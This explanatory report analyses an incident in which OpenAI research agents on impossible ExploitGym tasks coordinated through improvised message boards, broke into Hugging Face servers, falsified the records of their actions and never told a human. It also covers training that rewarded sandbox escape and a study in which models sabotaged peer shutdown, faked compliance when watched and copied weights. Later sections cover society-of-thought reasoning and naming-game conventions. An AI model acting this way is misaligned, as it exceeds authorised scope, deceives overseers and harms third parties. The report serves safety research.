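The agents may have cooperated partly because of how they receive information. A message from the board enters an agent's context as text, just as the original task does, and the agent has to infer how much authority it carries. Wijk and colleagues think the agents may have treated requests and assignments from their peers as instructions. One researcher pointed out to them that the agents had been trained to collaborate, which might explain this.

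### Doubts that rarely changed an action

The agents often recognised that they were doing something they were not supposed to do. Wijk and colleagues had a model search between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs of this. It found many, and it found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

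A few agents held back. One read about the malicious datasets on Hugging Face, judged that a malicious agent had made them, and stayed out of the attack. Another found a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided that the ethical risk was too great, but kept using stolen logins for other purposes.

An ethical objection most clearly stopped a plan when 38148c, the agent behind the logins and the first working attack on Hugging Face's servers, vetoed emailing a researcher. It could evidently tell that something was wrong and act on it, but strangely, it objected to a polite email and not to breaking into a company's servers. Its objection also reached an agent that had asked for consent and was waiting for an answer, whereas most doubts stayed in the chain of thought of an agent that then talked itself out of them.

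Only three to six agents considered telling a human, and none did. According to the model that analysed these cases, some of the agents thought that reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it. One recognised that it was looking at a massive security breach, asked itself "We can notify?" and answered "No user." No person was present in these runs, but the agents also did not look for another way to report. Some took their concerns to the board instead. One agent that found a private key in some logs posted a call for urgent containment there, but the board's other readers were agents engaged in the same hacking.

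The recorded reasons for this silence are more mundane than loyalty to the group. An agent working alone on a similar task might also have stayed silent, but nobody has published a comparison.

### Can the chains of thought be trusted?

So far this account of motives depends on what the agents wrote, and they may have had reasons to write something else.

Deliberate deception seems unlikely to have distorted the agents' chains of thought much. The agents went to great lengths to falsify the records of their actions, but a search for agents manipulating their own chains of thought found none, even though a grader with the full transcript could have read those too. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this is related to OpenAI's policy of trying not to train on chains of thought. If reasoning text had never affected a score, the agents would have had little reason to disguise it. OpenAI also found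 that its models' reasoning was highly explicit about attempts to deceive the grader.

An honest chain of thought can still leave out the real cause of an action. If training had made a model quick to answer any message that looked like it came from a colleague, the model would have no reason to mention the training. It might write that the information could be useful, which would also be true. Similarly, an agent that calls its action "altruistic" may be using the ordinary word for what it is about to do, even if the word played no part in the decision. Testing whether a stated reason matters would require removing it and seeing whether the behaviour changes. For example, one could convince an agent that the grader checks only the flag, then see whether it still joins the attack. The investigators could not try this because they could not run the internal research model.

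The tagging is also open to doubt, because GPT-5.6 Sol was known to make errors and to be credulous. The investigators could not rule out that it had also misled them on purpose, though they did not catch it lying. The figure of 97 out of 100 is so high that moderate errors would not change the conclusion. The figure of 21 for helping peers is less secure, because a model that overlooked brief or indirect remarks could easily have missed another 21.

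### Impossible tasks and long runs

The tasks largely explain which agents ended up on the board, whatever the agents' motives were. Of the tasks discussed there, 93% were among the 198 (of 898) that no model had ever solved, so an unsolved task was roughly 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

The creators estimated that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible, but only 22% had never been solved by any model. Either the estimate is too high, or models had already obtained the flags for some impossible tasks by a route nobody intended.

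An impossible task can draw an agent to the board by giving it a reason to look for an unorthodox solution. It also keeps the agent running, because an agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to participate on the board, and that its models rarely gave up on any task. Part of the factor of 47 may therefore reflect the extra running time more than the search for unorthodox solutions, since agents with solvable tasks may have finished before they came across the board.

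The same pattern had appeared in training two months earlier. On 8 May an agent without internet access had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files in Google Drive. It spent a long time looking for another way to get them, then tried to trick Artifactory into fetching them. The attempt failed and left a stray file behind. Four days later, another agent with a missing file wrote the first note to other agents. OpenAI had not meant to give either agent an impossible task. It says unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors make such tasks hard to avoid in training on this scale.

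### What training had rewarded

Everything outsiders know about the training comes from OpenAI, because the terms of the outside investigation excluded training. OpenAI also redacted some of the context about how it trained the internal research model. Its own staff searched the reasoning, actions and outputs of millions of runs from past training and evaluation.

OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for breaking out of their environment. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It found a flaw that let it write files where the original was stored, used this to access the original, and copied it into its answer. The answer matched perfectly and received a positive reward, so the update made this kind of behavior more likely. Another agent had to publish a post on a mock social media site with a particular timestamp, which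 the site did not let it set. The agent discovered that its browser had unrestricted control of the machine, gave itself the same control, and changed the time directly. It also received a positive reward. OpenAI reports that such probing became more common over part of a training run that contributed to the research model.

Training contributed to communication in a similar but less direct way. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, which lets a model start a small number of sub-agents, give them parts of a task and exchange messages with them. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised their own communication channel, and training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI believes the behaviour began because the models had learned that collaborating was worthwhile when they had the tool, and generalised this to settings where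 they did not.

OpenAI illustrates the improvised messages with an invented example, in which an agent writes its answer to question 12 into a web address that others can see and, in the same message, asks for the answer to question 19. If training scored each run by its own result, asking could raise the score, because another agent might reply. Sharing an answer could not raise it directly. But a training update strengthens everything in a successful run, and the effect on sharing would not cancel out as it does for other useless steps, because sharing would appear whenever the request did. Individual rewards could therefore teach a model to share answers as well as ask for them. OpenAI does not claim that this happened, but it would help explain why the agents shared their discoveries so freely.

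In the training run for which OpenAI published figures, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply. Agents seem to have increasingly used the channels for things that mattered, rather than communicating more often.

Even this rise has more than one possible explanation. OpenAI trained the research model while the first message board was filling up. If the measured run overlapped with that period, agents late in training would have had more to read and exchange than agents early on, even if they were no more inclined to do so.

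The events of July provide a rough check. Agents soon began posting again on an empty store, and on the main board they put their messages in folder names, whereas earlier agents had written them into files. Nothing on the new store could have taught them the habit of posting, so they must have brought it with them or been able to reinvent it quickly. There is no comparison with a similar model that had never trained alongside a message board. GPT-5.6 Sol might have served for this, but nobody has published how many of its instances had the chance to join.

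OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that resulted from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that misled other models. That explanation may fit the scale of the attack, but it is less convincing for the message boards. Several researchers told Wijk and colleagues that these models had shown a general tendency to create them since at least May, and improvised boards had also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents.

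The habit may depend on instructions, however. In an evaluation that OpenAI built after the incident, models attempting ExploitGym tasks were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the public ChatGPT product's software and system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the task). OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. They measured attacks on infrastructure, so they don't show whether the same prompt would have stopped agents from talking to one another.

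### Unintended or unrewarded?

OpenAI did not want the agents to act this way. Its statement on the incident, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, calls their actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. But training can reward behavior that the designers did not intend, and copying the hidden library earned full reward.

The case clearly meets the condition that the behavior was not specified. The ExploitGym agents had no prompt to communicate and no assigned coordinator, and each was instructed to use only one particular flaw. OpenAI did provide the shared store, but for installing software.

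Whether the agents' behaviour passes the test of being unrewarded depends on which behaviour is meant. The July runs were evaluations, in which scores do not normally change a model's weights, so the relevant rewards came earlier. According to OpenAI, training had rewarded both improvised communication and probing of infrastructure, at least in some cases. It had also rewarded sanctioned collaboration, which is similar. The message board and the break-ins therefore fail the test, even though nobody at OpenAI had chosen to reward them.

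OpenAI reports no training run that rewarded an agent for sacrificing its own task to help others. Training should have discouraged such sacrifices if each run received its own score, but it may have encouraged something close to them if OpenAI sometimes scored collaborating agents by their joint result. Outsiders do not know which scoring method OpenAI used. It is also unknown whether the holds, vetoes and recruiters had any precedent in training, because nobody has reported on this.

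The remaining test is whether a lone instance would show the same behaviour. A lone instance would sometimes cheat or break in. The agent with the spreadsheet was working by itself when it tried to misuse Artifactory, and so was the one that copied the library. Nobody has tested the willingness to help by giving a single agent a board of old messages with no one left to answer. The case for emergence therefore rests much more on what the agents did with each other's help than on any new inclination that came from being in a group.

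### Other explanations for the cooperation

Self-interest would explain much of the cooperation, even without training. Agents with impossible tasks all needed a way past the same imagined grader, and sharing ideas was a reasonable way to look for one. Self-interest also fits the motives in the table and 49903's refusal to take a risk. It does not explain why agents handed over their notes just before stopping, or why they left behind processes whose reports they would never read. A purely self-interested agent that thought it had already lost would have been indifferent to helping others, and recruiters would have had no reason to appeal to fairness if the agents had cared only about themselves.

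Imitation of people may well explain the agents' manners and organisational roles, but by itself it does not explain why they showed some human habits and not others. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, including accounts of teams under pressure, and these agents apologised, thanked each other and invoked honour. Human teams also have members who let others do the work and, occasionally, one who reports wrongdoing. The investigators noticed no agent that left the work to others and found none that reported the wrongdoing.

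A third possibility is that training made the models helpful towards anyone who asks. Developers want a model to carry out requests, and a request from a peer looks much like one from a user. This would explain why agents so readily accepted assignments from a coordinator that had no power over them. However, only a quarter of the tagged agents gave an assignment or a division of labour as a reason for joining the attack, and many agents offered help before anyone had asked. They were also selective, following requests from the board that went against the instructions in their original task.

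OpenAI's explanation covers more of the evidence than any of these, because a learned habit of collaborating predicts unprompted sharing as well as compliance. But the habit alone doesn't explain why it dominated the agents' behavior in this evaluation, which also depends on the impossible tasks, or what the agents worked on, which depends on some version of the shared obstacle. A combination of the three seems most likely, but no experiment has tested any of it. One could put versions of the model saved before and after its training with the collaboration tool into clean environments, and vary who sends a request and who would benefit. If the earlier version helped strangers just as readily, OpenAI's explanation would be hard to defend.

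### Models that protect other models

Other models have also acted on behalf of a peer without being told to. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 paper from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. The researchers gave a model some information about its past interactions with another model and a task that could lead to the other model being shut down, but did not tell it to protect the other model.

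All eight did so at least some of the time. They slipped errors into their answers or changed settings to disable the shutdown. Some pretended to comply only when they expected to be watched, and some tried to copy the other model's weights to another server. The effect was stronger when the peer had been cooperative, with rates up to 99%, but it also appeared when the model recognised the peer as uncooperative. Models also resisted their own shutdown more strongly when a peer was present. An earlier version of the study, which Fortune (2026) covered in April, reported the same behaviour in all seven models it tested.

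One reason for caution is that the scenarios were staged. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes one in which a fictional company named OpenBrain told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server. A model may treat such a scene as a story, and stories about machines that resist being switched off are common in training text. The 99% figure is also a maximum, so it is a poor guide to the typical case. Telling a model about its history with a peer may suggest that the relationship is supposed to matter. And a model that will not delete a peer might be just as reluctant to delete a valuable database, in which case the behaviour would reflect caution about irreversible actions and have little to do with peers. Comparing the two cases would help to settle this.

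Even if the finding holds up, it concerns single models. A description of a peer was enough to produce the tendency, so it does not depend on a group. The tendency was unspecified, since the researchers never asked for it, but this does not establish what training had rewarded.

It is also unclear whether the OpenAI agents had the same tendency. They warned one another away from experiments that had killed a run. But recruiters also looked for agents to run such experiments, and one agent approved a test on condition that the volunteer accept "permadeath". A strong drive to keep peers running would have hindered this. The agents in July seem to have cared more about the group's project than about the survival of its members.

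## How reinforcement learning produces a conversation inside a single model

A model working alone can write text that reads like teamwork. Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before they answer, often ask and answer their own questions, object to their own steps and change course. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) argues that these models reason better because they simulate several perspectives that question and correct one another, which it calls a "society of thought". If so, training that scores only the answer can produce social behaviour within a single model.

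### Counting voices in a chain of thought

Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems, mostly in logic, mathematics and science, to six models. Two were reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The other four were ordinary instruction-following models, which the researchers also asked to write out their reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct were the most useful of these because they share origins with R1 and QwQ respectively.

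Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, served as the judge and counted four behaviours in each chain of thought. The last two columns of the table compare how many chains showed a behaviour more than once, on the same problems and after adjusting for length.

| Behaviour | R1, average count | V3, average count | R1 minus V3, adjusted (points) | QwQ minus Qwen, adjusted (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posing a question and answering it | 6.74 | 3.07 | 34.5 | 45.9 |
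| Shifting to another idea or approach | 3.47 | 1.09 | 21.3 | 37.8 |
| Conflict ("Wait, that can't be right") | 3.19 | 1.50 | 1.2 | 29.3 |
| Reconciling conflicting views | 1.97 | 0.61 | 19.1 | 34.4 |

Most of the differences are large, but R1's lead in conflict after the adjustment is only 1.2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. R1 contradicted itself twice as often as V3 mainly because it wrote more. This fits poorly with a theory of internal debate, although QwQ does show the expected difference.

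The judge also applied a scheme that the sociologist Robert Bales devised for discussions in small groups. R1 asked for information 2.67 times per chain, compared with 0.01 for V3. R1 showed almost no solidarity or antagonism. Signs of tension, which include expressions of uncertainty, made up most of QwQ's "negative" emotional roles and outnumbered disagreements by about three to one.

The judge estimated how many perspectives each chain contained, filled in a ten-question personality test for each one and described its expertise. It then assigned every passage to a perspective. It found five perspectives in R1's work on a chemistry problem, including a methodical planner and a sceptical checker, but only one in V3's work on the same problem. The LessWrong forum post *a closer look at the societies of thought paper* estimates from a chart that the reasoning models averaged 2.9 perspectives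 and the others 1.4.

Kim and colleagues tested the judge on transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers closely followed the true number (rank correlation 0.86). It correctly attributed 82% of the text with two speakers and 69% with four. The LessWrong commentary calls this good evidence that the judge can recognise perspectives, but notes that the personality scores were not checked as rigorously.

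Every debate in this test had at least two speakers, so the test cannot show how often the judge finds several voices in one person's work. The judge's instructions made that mistake likely, because they listed "wait", "but", "let me check" and a move to another part of the problem as possible signs of a new perspective. A student who checks her own sums aloud could therefore count as two people. One could run the judge on a mathematician's private working notes, and if it found three perspectives there too, the figure of 2.9 would mean much less.

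### Amplifying surprise

Counting shows only that conversation and good reasoning occur together. To find out whether one affects the other, Kim and colleagues intervened inside DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a smaller model derived from R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to something recognisable. They chose feature 30939, which responds to expressions of surprise or realisation such as "Oh!" and is active mostly in conversations. While the model wrote, they added the feature to its activity at every token:

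$$h'_t = h_t + s \cdot d_{30939}$$

Here h_t is the activity at token t, d is the direction that represents the feature, and s is the strength of the push. The task was Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, the player can use 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

On 1,024 puzzles, the model scored 27.1% without the push and 54.8% with a push of strength +10. All four conversational behaviours became more frequent, and so did checking results against the target. At −10, accuracy fell to 23.8%.

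The doubling in accuracy comes from one hand-picked feature. Randomly chosen conversational features, which are a better guide to the effect of conversation in general, raised accuracy by only about four percentage points more than random features of other kinds.

The negative push also fits the theory poorly. It removed slightly more conflict (1.35 instances per chain) than the positive push added (1.06), but it lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points, while the positive push raised it by 27.7. If conflict itself were responsible for the gain, removing it should have hurt accuracy more.

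The LessWrong commentary points out that the experiment cannot rule out an unknown process that improves the reasoning and separately makes it sound like a conversation. That process could be persistence. In the published example, the model without the push writes one short paragraph and submits a wrong answer, while with the push it tries combination after combination until one works. On a puzzle where every attempt is easy to check, more attempts should help whether or not the reasoning sounds like a conversation.

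### Rewarding only right answers

The next experiment followed the behaviour as it developed. Kim and colleagues started with Qwen-2.5-3B, a small base model, meaning one that has learned to predict text but has had no training in following instructions. They prompted it to solve Countdown puzzles step by step and trained it for 250 steps with PPO. The reward was

$$R = 0.9 \times \text{accuracy} + 0.1 \times \text{format}$$

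Accuracy was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Format was 1 if the model put its reasoning and its answer between the right markers. The model earned nothing directly for asking questions or disagreeing.

Accuracy on separate test puzzles rose from almost zero to about 58%, and the model's reasoning became more conversational. Questions and answers appeared first, followed by shifts and conflicts. Shifts declined after about step 160, when the model could reach answers with fewer of them. Reconciliation hardly increased, and Kim and colleagues think this suggests that the approaches competed rather than combined.

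At step 40, the model in the published example only lists equations. At step 120, it writes "we" and alternates between attempts and remarks such as "Again, no luck". The judge assigned the attempts to one persona and most of the remarks to another.

That second example is less impressive as problem-solving. The model had to make 14 from 3, 44, 56 and 66. Only four of its eight attempts were distinct, since three of them come to 37 and three to 163 when worked out correctly. It then suggested that the puzzle might be impossible, but 44 − 3 × (66 − 56) works, and the model never tried multiplying. One example is weak evidence about the typical case, but it shows that a model can adopt the form of a discussion without getting the benefit of a second opinion.

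The conversation was unspecified, because neither the prompt nor the reward required one. It is harder to say whether it was unrewarded. Suppose that runs in which the model questions its own result succeed 30% of the time, and other runs succeed 20% of the time. Over many runs, training will favour the questioning even though the reward formula does not mention it. If conversation helps the model find answers, then training rewarded it as a means to those answers, just as OpenAI's training rewarded copying the hidden library. The conversation can count as unrewarded only in the narrower sense that nobody scored the conversation itself.

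It also cannot be an emergent property of a group, since a single instance produces it alone.

### Dialogue against monologue

A rise in conversation during training might still be a by-product of getting better at puzzles. Kim and colleagues therefore trained some models to produce conversation before reinforcement learning began. A larger model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, wrote dialogues in which two, three or four characters solve a problem together, and the researchers kept 600 that reached the right answer. It also wrote monologues solving the same problems. The researchers trained one copy of the small model to imitate the dialogues and another to imitate the monologues, then gave both the same reinforcement learning. They repeated the experiment with a second small model, Llama-3.2-3B.

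| Model and training step | After dialogue | After monologue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40% | 18% |

Dialogue sped up learning in both models. However, according to the LessWrong commentary, the Qwen model without any such preparation was at 6% at step 40, so monologue alone accounted for 22 points of the dialogue-prepared model's 32-point lead. The commentary also reports that the two prepared Qwen models ended at almost the same accuracy, while the two Llama models did not, so dialogue raised final accuracy only in Llama. The abstract of *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* on the ICML 2026 website claims faster improvement only over base models and does not mention monologue, perhaps for brevity.

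The two sets of training texts also differed in more than the number of voices. In one published pair, a character in the dialogue wrongly rules out a pair of numbers and another character objects, whereas the monologue goes straight to the answer. The instructions for writing the dialogues said that disagreement can be helpful. The dialogue model may have learned faster because its training texts showed mistakes being corrected. A third set of texts, in which one voice makes the same mistakes and corrects them itself, would show whether having several characters helps.

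Other formats can help too. *What If Chain-of-Thought Is Not Enough?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on QOC, a structured way of making decisions, improved the answers of models with 9 and 27 billion weights, though a model with 0.8 billion struggled with the format. The paper measures answer quality through pairwise comparisons, so its results are hard to compare with accuracy on Countdown, but they support the idea that some of the gain may come from having a suitable structure.

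Kim and colleagues also found that a habit learned from Countdown dialogues carried over to a very different task, judging whether political claims are true. Models that had first been trained on the dialogues improved faster than models that hadn't. But this comparison had no group trained on monologues, so the advantage might come from any extra practice at step-by-step reasoning.

### Which parts of the conversation help

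Kim and colleagues estimate that social behaviours account for more than 20% of the reasoning models' advantage in accuracy. This estimate is rough, because the supplement gives a total effect of 0.26 but the parts it lists add up to only 0.14.

In the detailed estimates, questions followed by answers and "positive" roles are associated with higher accuracy, while shifts of perspective and conflicts are associated with slightly lower accuracy. Nearly all of R1's positive roles were expressions of agreement, such as "Yes, that makes sense". A model may well write this because its reasoning is going well, and object more often because it has made a mistake, so neither association establishes causation. Still, the estimates don't support the idea that internal disagreement makes these models accurate.

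Independent evidence points in a similar direction. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, studied 15,282 reasoning traces from 15 smaller models. They did not count voices, but some of the behaviours they measured are close to those in the society-of-thought study. For each behaviour b they calculated

$$\text{Lift}(b) = P(\text{correct} \mid b \text{ present}) - P(\text{correct} \mid b \text{ absent})$$

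Models trained to reason corrected themselves in about 21–55% of their answers, compared with 3–15% for the others. They also considered alternatives and expressed uncertainty far more often. Yet in the text-only models, considering alternatives had a lift of just 1 percentage point, and expressing uncertainty had a lift of −14. Self-correction did better, at 12 points. Confidence that matched the strength of the reasoning had a lift of about 80 points, but training to reason had hardly made it more common. (The judge in this study saw the correct answers, which may have inflated that last figure.)

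Lift is misleading if a behaviour mostly appears on hard questions. Nyandwi and colleagues therefore had Qwen3-4B answer each of 250 mathematics problems eight times and compared its answers to the same problem. When the model reasoned at length, answers with self-correction were right about 27 percentage points more often than answers without it. Expressing uncertainty made almost no difference. So some of the conversation-like behaviour probably helps, but the useful part seems to be catching and fixing mistakes, which a single voice can do.

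### Voices without separate agents

The LessWrong commentary offers three accounts of what the voices might be. The model may have learned that certain patterns of speech are useful, and these happen to resemble a conversation. It may contain internal representations of several different reasoners. Or it may be combining competing hypotheses, which produces text that sounds like a discussion.

The first account needs the fewest assumptions. A base model has already been trained on many human arguments, lessons and answered questions, and reinforcement learning only has to make some of those patterns more frequent. An inherited style could still be useful. In human writing, "wait" often comes just before someone notices an error, so a model that writes "wait" may become more likely to look for one. One could test the first account by removing most dialogue from a model's original training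 text and seeing whether rewarding correct answers still produced a conversation.

*To Think or Not To Think* (2026) finds that reasoning models are generally no better than comparable models without reasoning training at working out what different people know and believe, and that R1 does not generally beat V3. This is evidence against the second account, because one might expect a model containing several simulated minds to be good at these tasks. The evidence is weak, though, because R1 improved dramatically on one of the tests when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options, and because arguing with an imagined colleague may take different skills from keeping track of who knows what.

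Even if the second account were right, the voices would not be separate agents. They share one set of weights and one context, and the model writes each passage with access to everything before it. No voice can hold information that another lacks, or run an experiment and report back. If the context contains a misreading of the problem, the sceptical checker starts from it too. The OpenAI agents had to ask one another for notes because each had seen different things, and the possible advantages of a real team depend largely on such differences. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the chains of thought are discussions in a simulated group or one mind's simulation of a discussion.

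The word "we" in a transcript from a real group is weak evidence that the agents identified with the group. The agents in July often wrote "we" in their chains of thought, but a small model that practised arithmetic puzzles by itself also came to write it. Better evidence of a collective has to come from what agents do when they receive different information or when one of them is missing.

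## How populations of models settle on conventions and acquire biases no member has

Researchers use the naming game to study how a community can come to share a word without anyone choosing it. Agents that start out identical gather different information during the game because they meet different partners. Researchers have run the game with human volunteers, and Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran it with language models in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. Groups of models agreed on a name, and they often favoured one that the models had not preferred at the start.

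### The rules of the naming game

One interaction goes as follows.

1. A program picks two agents at random from the population.
2. Each agent receives a list of permitted names, such as Q and M, in random order. It also receives a record of its own last five interactions: what it played, what its partner played and how many points it got.
3. Both agents choose a name without seeing the other's choice.
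4. If the names match, each agent gains 100 points. If they differ, each loses 50.
5. Each agent adds the result to its memory, and the program picks another pair.

The points are only text in the prompt and, unlike a reward in training, do not change the model's weights. The agents also cannot see the population. Each agent chooses Player 1's move from a prompt that describes a 100-round game between "Player 1" and "Player 2", so it cannot know that its partner keeps changing. No agent earns points for agreement across the whole group.

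The classic version of the game, which Ashery and colleagues used as their theoretical model, is easier to work through by hand. Each agent keeps a list of the names it knows. One agent says a random name from its list, or picks a new one if the list is empty. If the hearer doesn't know the name, it adds the name to its list. If it does, both agents delete every other name from their lists. Here is one possible game with four agents.

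| Step | Speaker and hearer | Name | A knows | B knows | C knows | D knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B | Q | Q | Q | – | – |
| 2 | C to D | M | Q | Q | M | M |
| 3 | A to C | Q | Q | Q | M, Q | M |
| 4 | C to B | Q (match) | Q | Q | Q | M |
| 5 | B to D | Q | Q | Q | Q | M, Q |
| 6 | D to A | Q (match) | Q | Q | Q | Q |

After step 2 the names are tied. Q wins because each match removes M from someone's list, which makes the next match on Q more likely. Chance has a large effect in such a small group. If C had said M at step 4, B would have added M to its list and the names would have been tied again. Over many games between unbiased agents, each name wins half the time.

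### Reaching agreement

Ashery and colleagues tested three open models from Meta (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, each with 70 billion weights) and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the main experiment, 24 copies of one model chose from ten letters. Matches were rare at first, and several letters were about equally popular. Then one letter quickly took over. Groups of every model except Llama 2, the oldest, had settled on a letter by population round 15. A population round includes more turns in larger groups, so that each agent gets a similar number whatever the group's size. In further tests with Llama 3, groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, at a similar speed, and so did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

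Pairs unsurprisingly learn to match, since the prompt offers points for it. Agreement across the group is slightly less obvious, because the population would split into camps if every agent stuck to the first name it matched on. But the classic game also predicts group-wide agreement, with agents that are only a few lines of code. Agreement alone is therefore weak evidence of anything new in a group of language models. The choice of name is more interesting, because the rules don't favour any letter.

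### A bias that appears by the third interaction

When the whole alphabet was available, populations settled on A because individual agents overwhelmingly chose A on their first move. To look for a bias without such an individual preference, Ashery and colleagues offered only Q and M. They recorded thousands of first choices by agents with empty memories, then ran 40 populations of each model.

| Model | Single agents choosing M first | Populations settling on M |
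|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

None of the first-choice figures differs significantly from 50%. Llama 3 agents' first choices leaned very slightly towards Q, but every Llama 3 population settled on M. The evidence for Claude is weak, because a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. The effect also varies with the names. According to the supplement to the preprint, *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), all 40 Llama 3 populations chose X over Y and all 40 chose Alice over Bob, but F beat J by only 24 to 16, which could easily be chance.

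To find where the bias comes from, Ashery and colleagues examined how Llama 3.1 responds to each possible memory. After one interaction, agents kept their name 99.4% of the time if it had matched their partner's and switched 97.3% of the time if it had not. This behaviour favours neither name. It also could not produce agreement by itself, because two mismatched agents would just swap names, leaving the totals unchanged.

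The asymmetry appears once agents remember two interactions. Agents that played M, then Q, and failed both times went back to M 84.8% of the time, while agents that played Q, then M, and failed both times went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. Unbiased agents would return to their first name equally often in either order. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, the chance of playing M at the third interaction was 56.3%, and these two histories account for nearly four fifths of the excess over 50%. So the bias comes mostly from how Llama 3.1 breaks a tie after repeated failure, though it is not known why the model favours M.

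The game amplifies a modest lead of 56 to 44. If agents with those odds meet at random, about 32% of pairs match on M and 19% on Q, a ratio of about five to three. Agents nearly always keep a name that has just matched, so more of them play M next time, and the lead grows until Q disappears.

Ashery and colleagues also tested a base version of Llama 3.1, trained only to predict text. It initially had no preference between two random strings, but after one interaction it chose one of them 63% of the time on average. The bias therefore does not require instruction training. After a match, the base model repeated the successful name only 47% or 69% of the time, depending on the name, compared with about 99% for the instruction-trained model. The comparison is rough because the names were different, but it suggests that later training contributed much of the coordination.

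### Overturning a convention

Once a population has agreed on a convention, a few agents that refuse to follow it can sometimes convert the rest. Ashery and colleagues started with populations whose agents remembered only one name, then introduced a committed minority of agents that always played the other name. They looked for the critical mass, the smallest minority that could convert everyone else. For most models, a conversion counted only if it happened within 30 population rounds.

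| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Theoretical estimates of the critical mass range from 10% to 40%, and experiments with people support a figure of about 25%. The language models have no common threshold. In the three Llama models, Q was easier to overturn than M, as expected from their bias. Claude's thresholds for Q and M were equal, which is consistent with the weak evidence that it had a bias.

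The zero for Llama 3.1 means that a population in full agreement on Q switched to M on its own. Even after repeated matches on Q, its agents played M about 1% of the time in the early rounds, and these deviations were probably enough to start the change. Llama 2's 67%, by contrast, is a majority.

The exact numbers are uncertain because each condition had only ten runs, or three for Llama 3, which also had a shorter memory than the other models. But the differences between models are large, so anyone protecting a group of agents from manipulation could not rely on a threshold from human experiments or from another model.

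### From two agents to ten thousand

Most of these experiments used 24 agents. Largely the same team, Flint, Aiello and colleagues, later varied group size in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026). They used GPT-4o, Microsoft's Phi-4, Llama 3.1 and QwQ-32B, with eleven pairs of socially loaded words such as "man" and "woman".

Simulating thousands of agents directly would have taken too much computation. But an agent's choice depends only on its memory, and with two words and up to five remembered interactions, only 1,365 memories are possible. Flint and colleagues recorded each model's probability of choosing each word under every possible memory, then simulated populations by drawing from those probabilities. The 2025 preprint of *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* reports a check on Phi-4 in which the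 stored probabilities differed significantly from the model's live answers for 4 of 64 memories, when chance alone would produce about three such differences.

Some groups of 24 agents amplified their members' initial preference, a few reversed it, and others developed a preference although their members began neutral. Single Llama 3.1 agents, for example, preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The preferred word also varied by model. When choosing between "her" and "his", QwQ and Phi-4 populations favoured "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations favoured "his", even though single agents of all four models behaved almost identically.

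Larger groups were more predictable. GPT-4o agents started neutral between "White" and "African", and the share of populations that settled on "African" rose with the number of agents.

| Agents | Populations settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. This size ranged from 2 agents (Llama 3.1 on "short" and "tall") to about 10,000 (QwQ on "Black" and "White").

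The figures from the earlier experiment help explain why group size matters. Suppose each agent independently plays M with probability 56.3%. In a group of 24, the number of M players averages 1.5 above an even split but typically varies by about 2.4, so Q quite often takes an early lead. In a group of 1,000, it averages 63 above an even split and typically varies by about 16, so Q almost never leads. Flint and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. Small groups quickly settle on whichever word gets ahead by luck, which tends to reflect the agents' first preferences. Larger groups take longer, so the agents' reactions to their memories have time to dominate. This is presumably why the reversal in Llama 3.1 needed at least six agents.

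### The mathematics of large groups

For very large populations, Flint and colleagues replaced the simulation with an equation that leaves out chance altogether:

$$\dot{x}_k = \sum_{i,j} p_{ijk}\, x_i\, x_j \;-\; x_k$$

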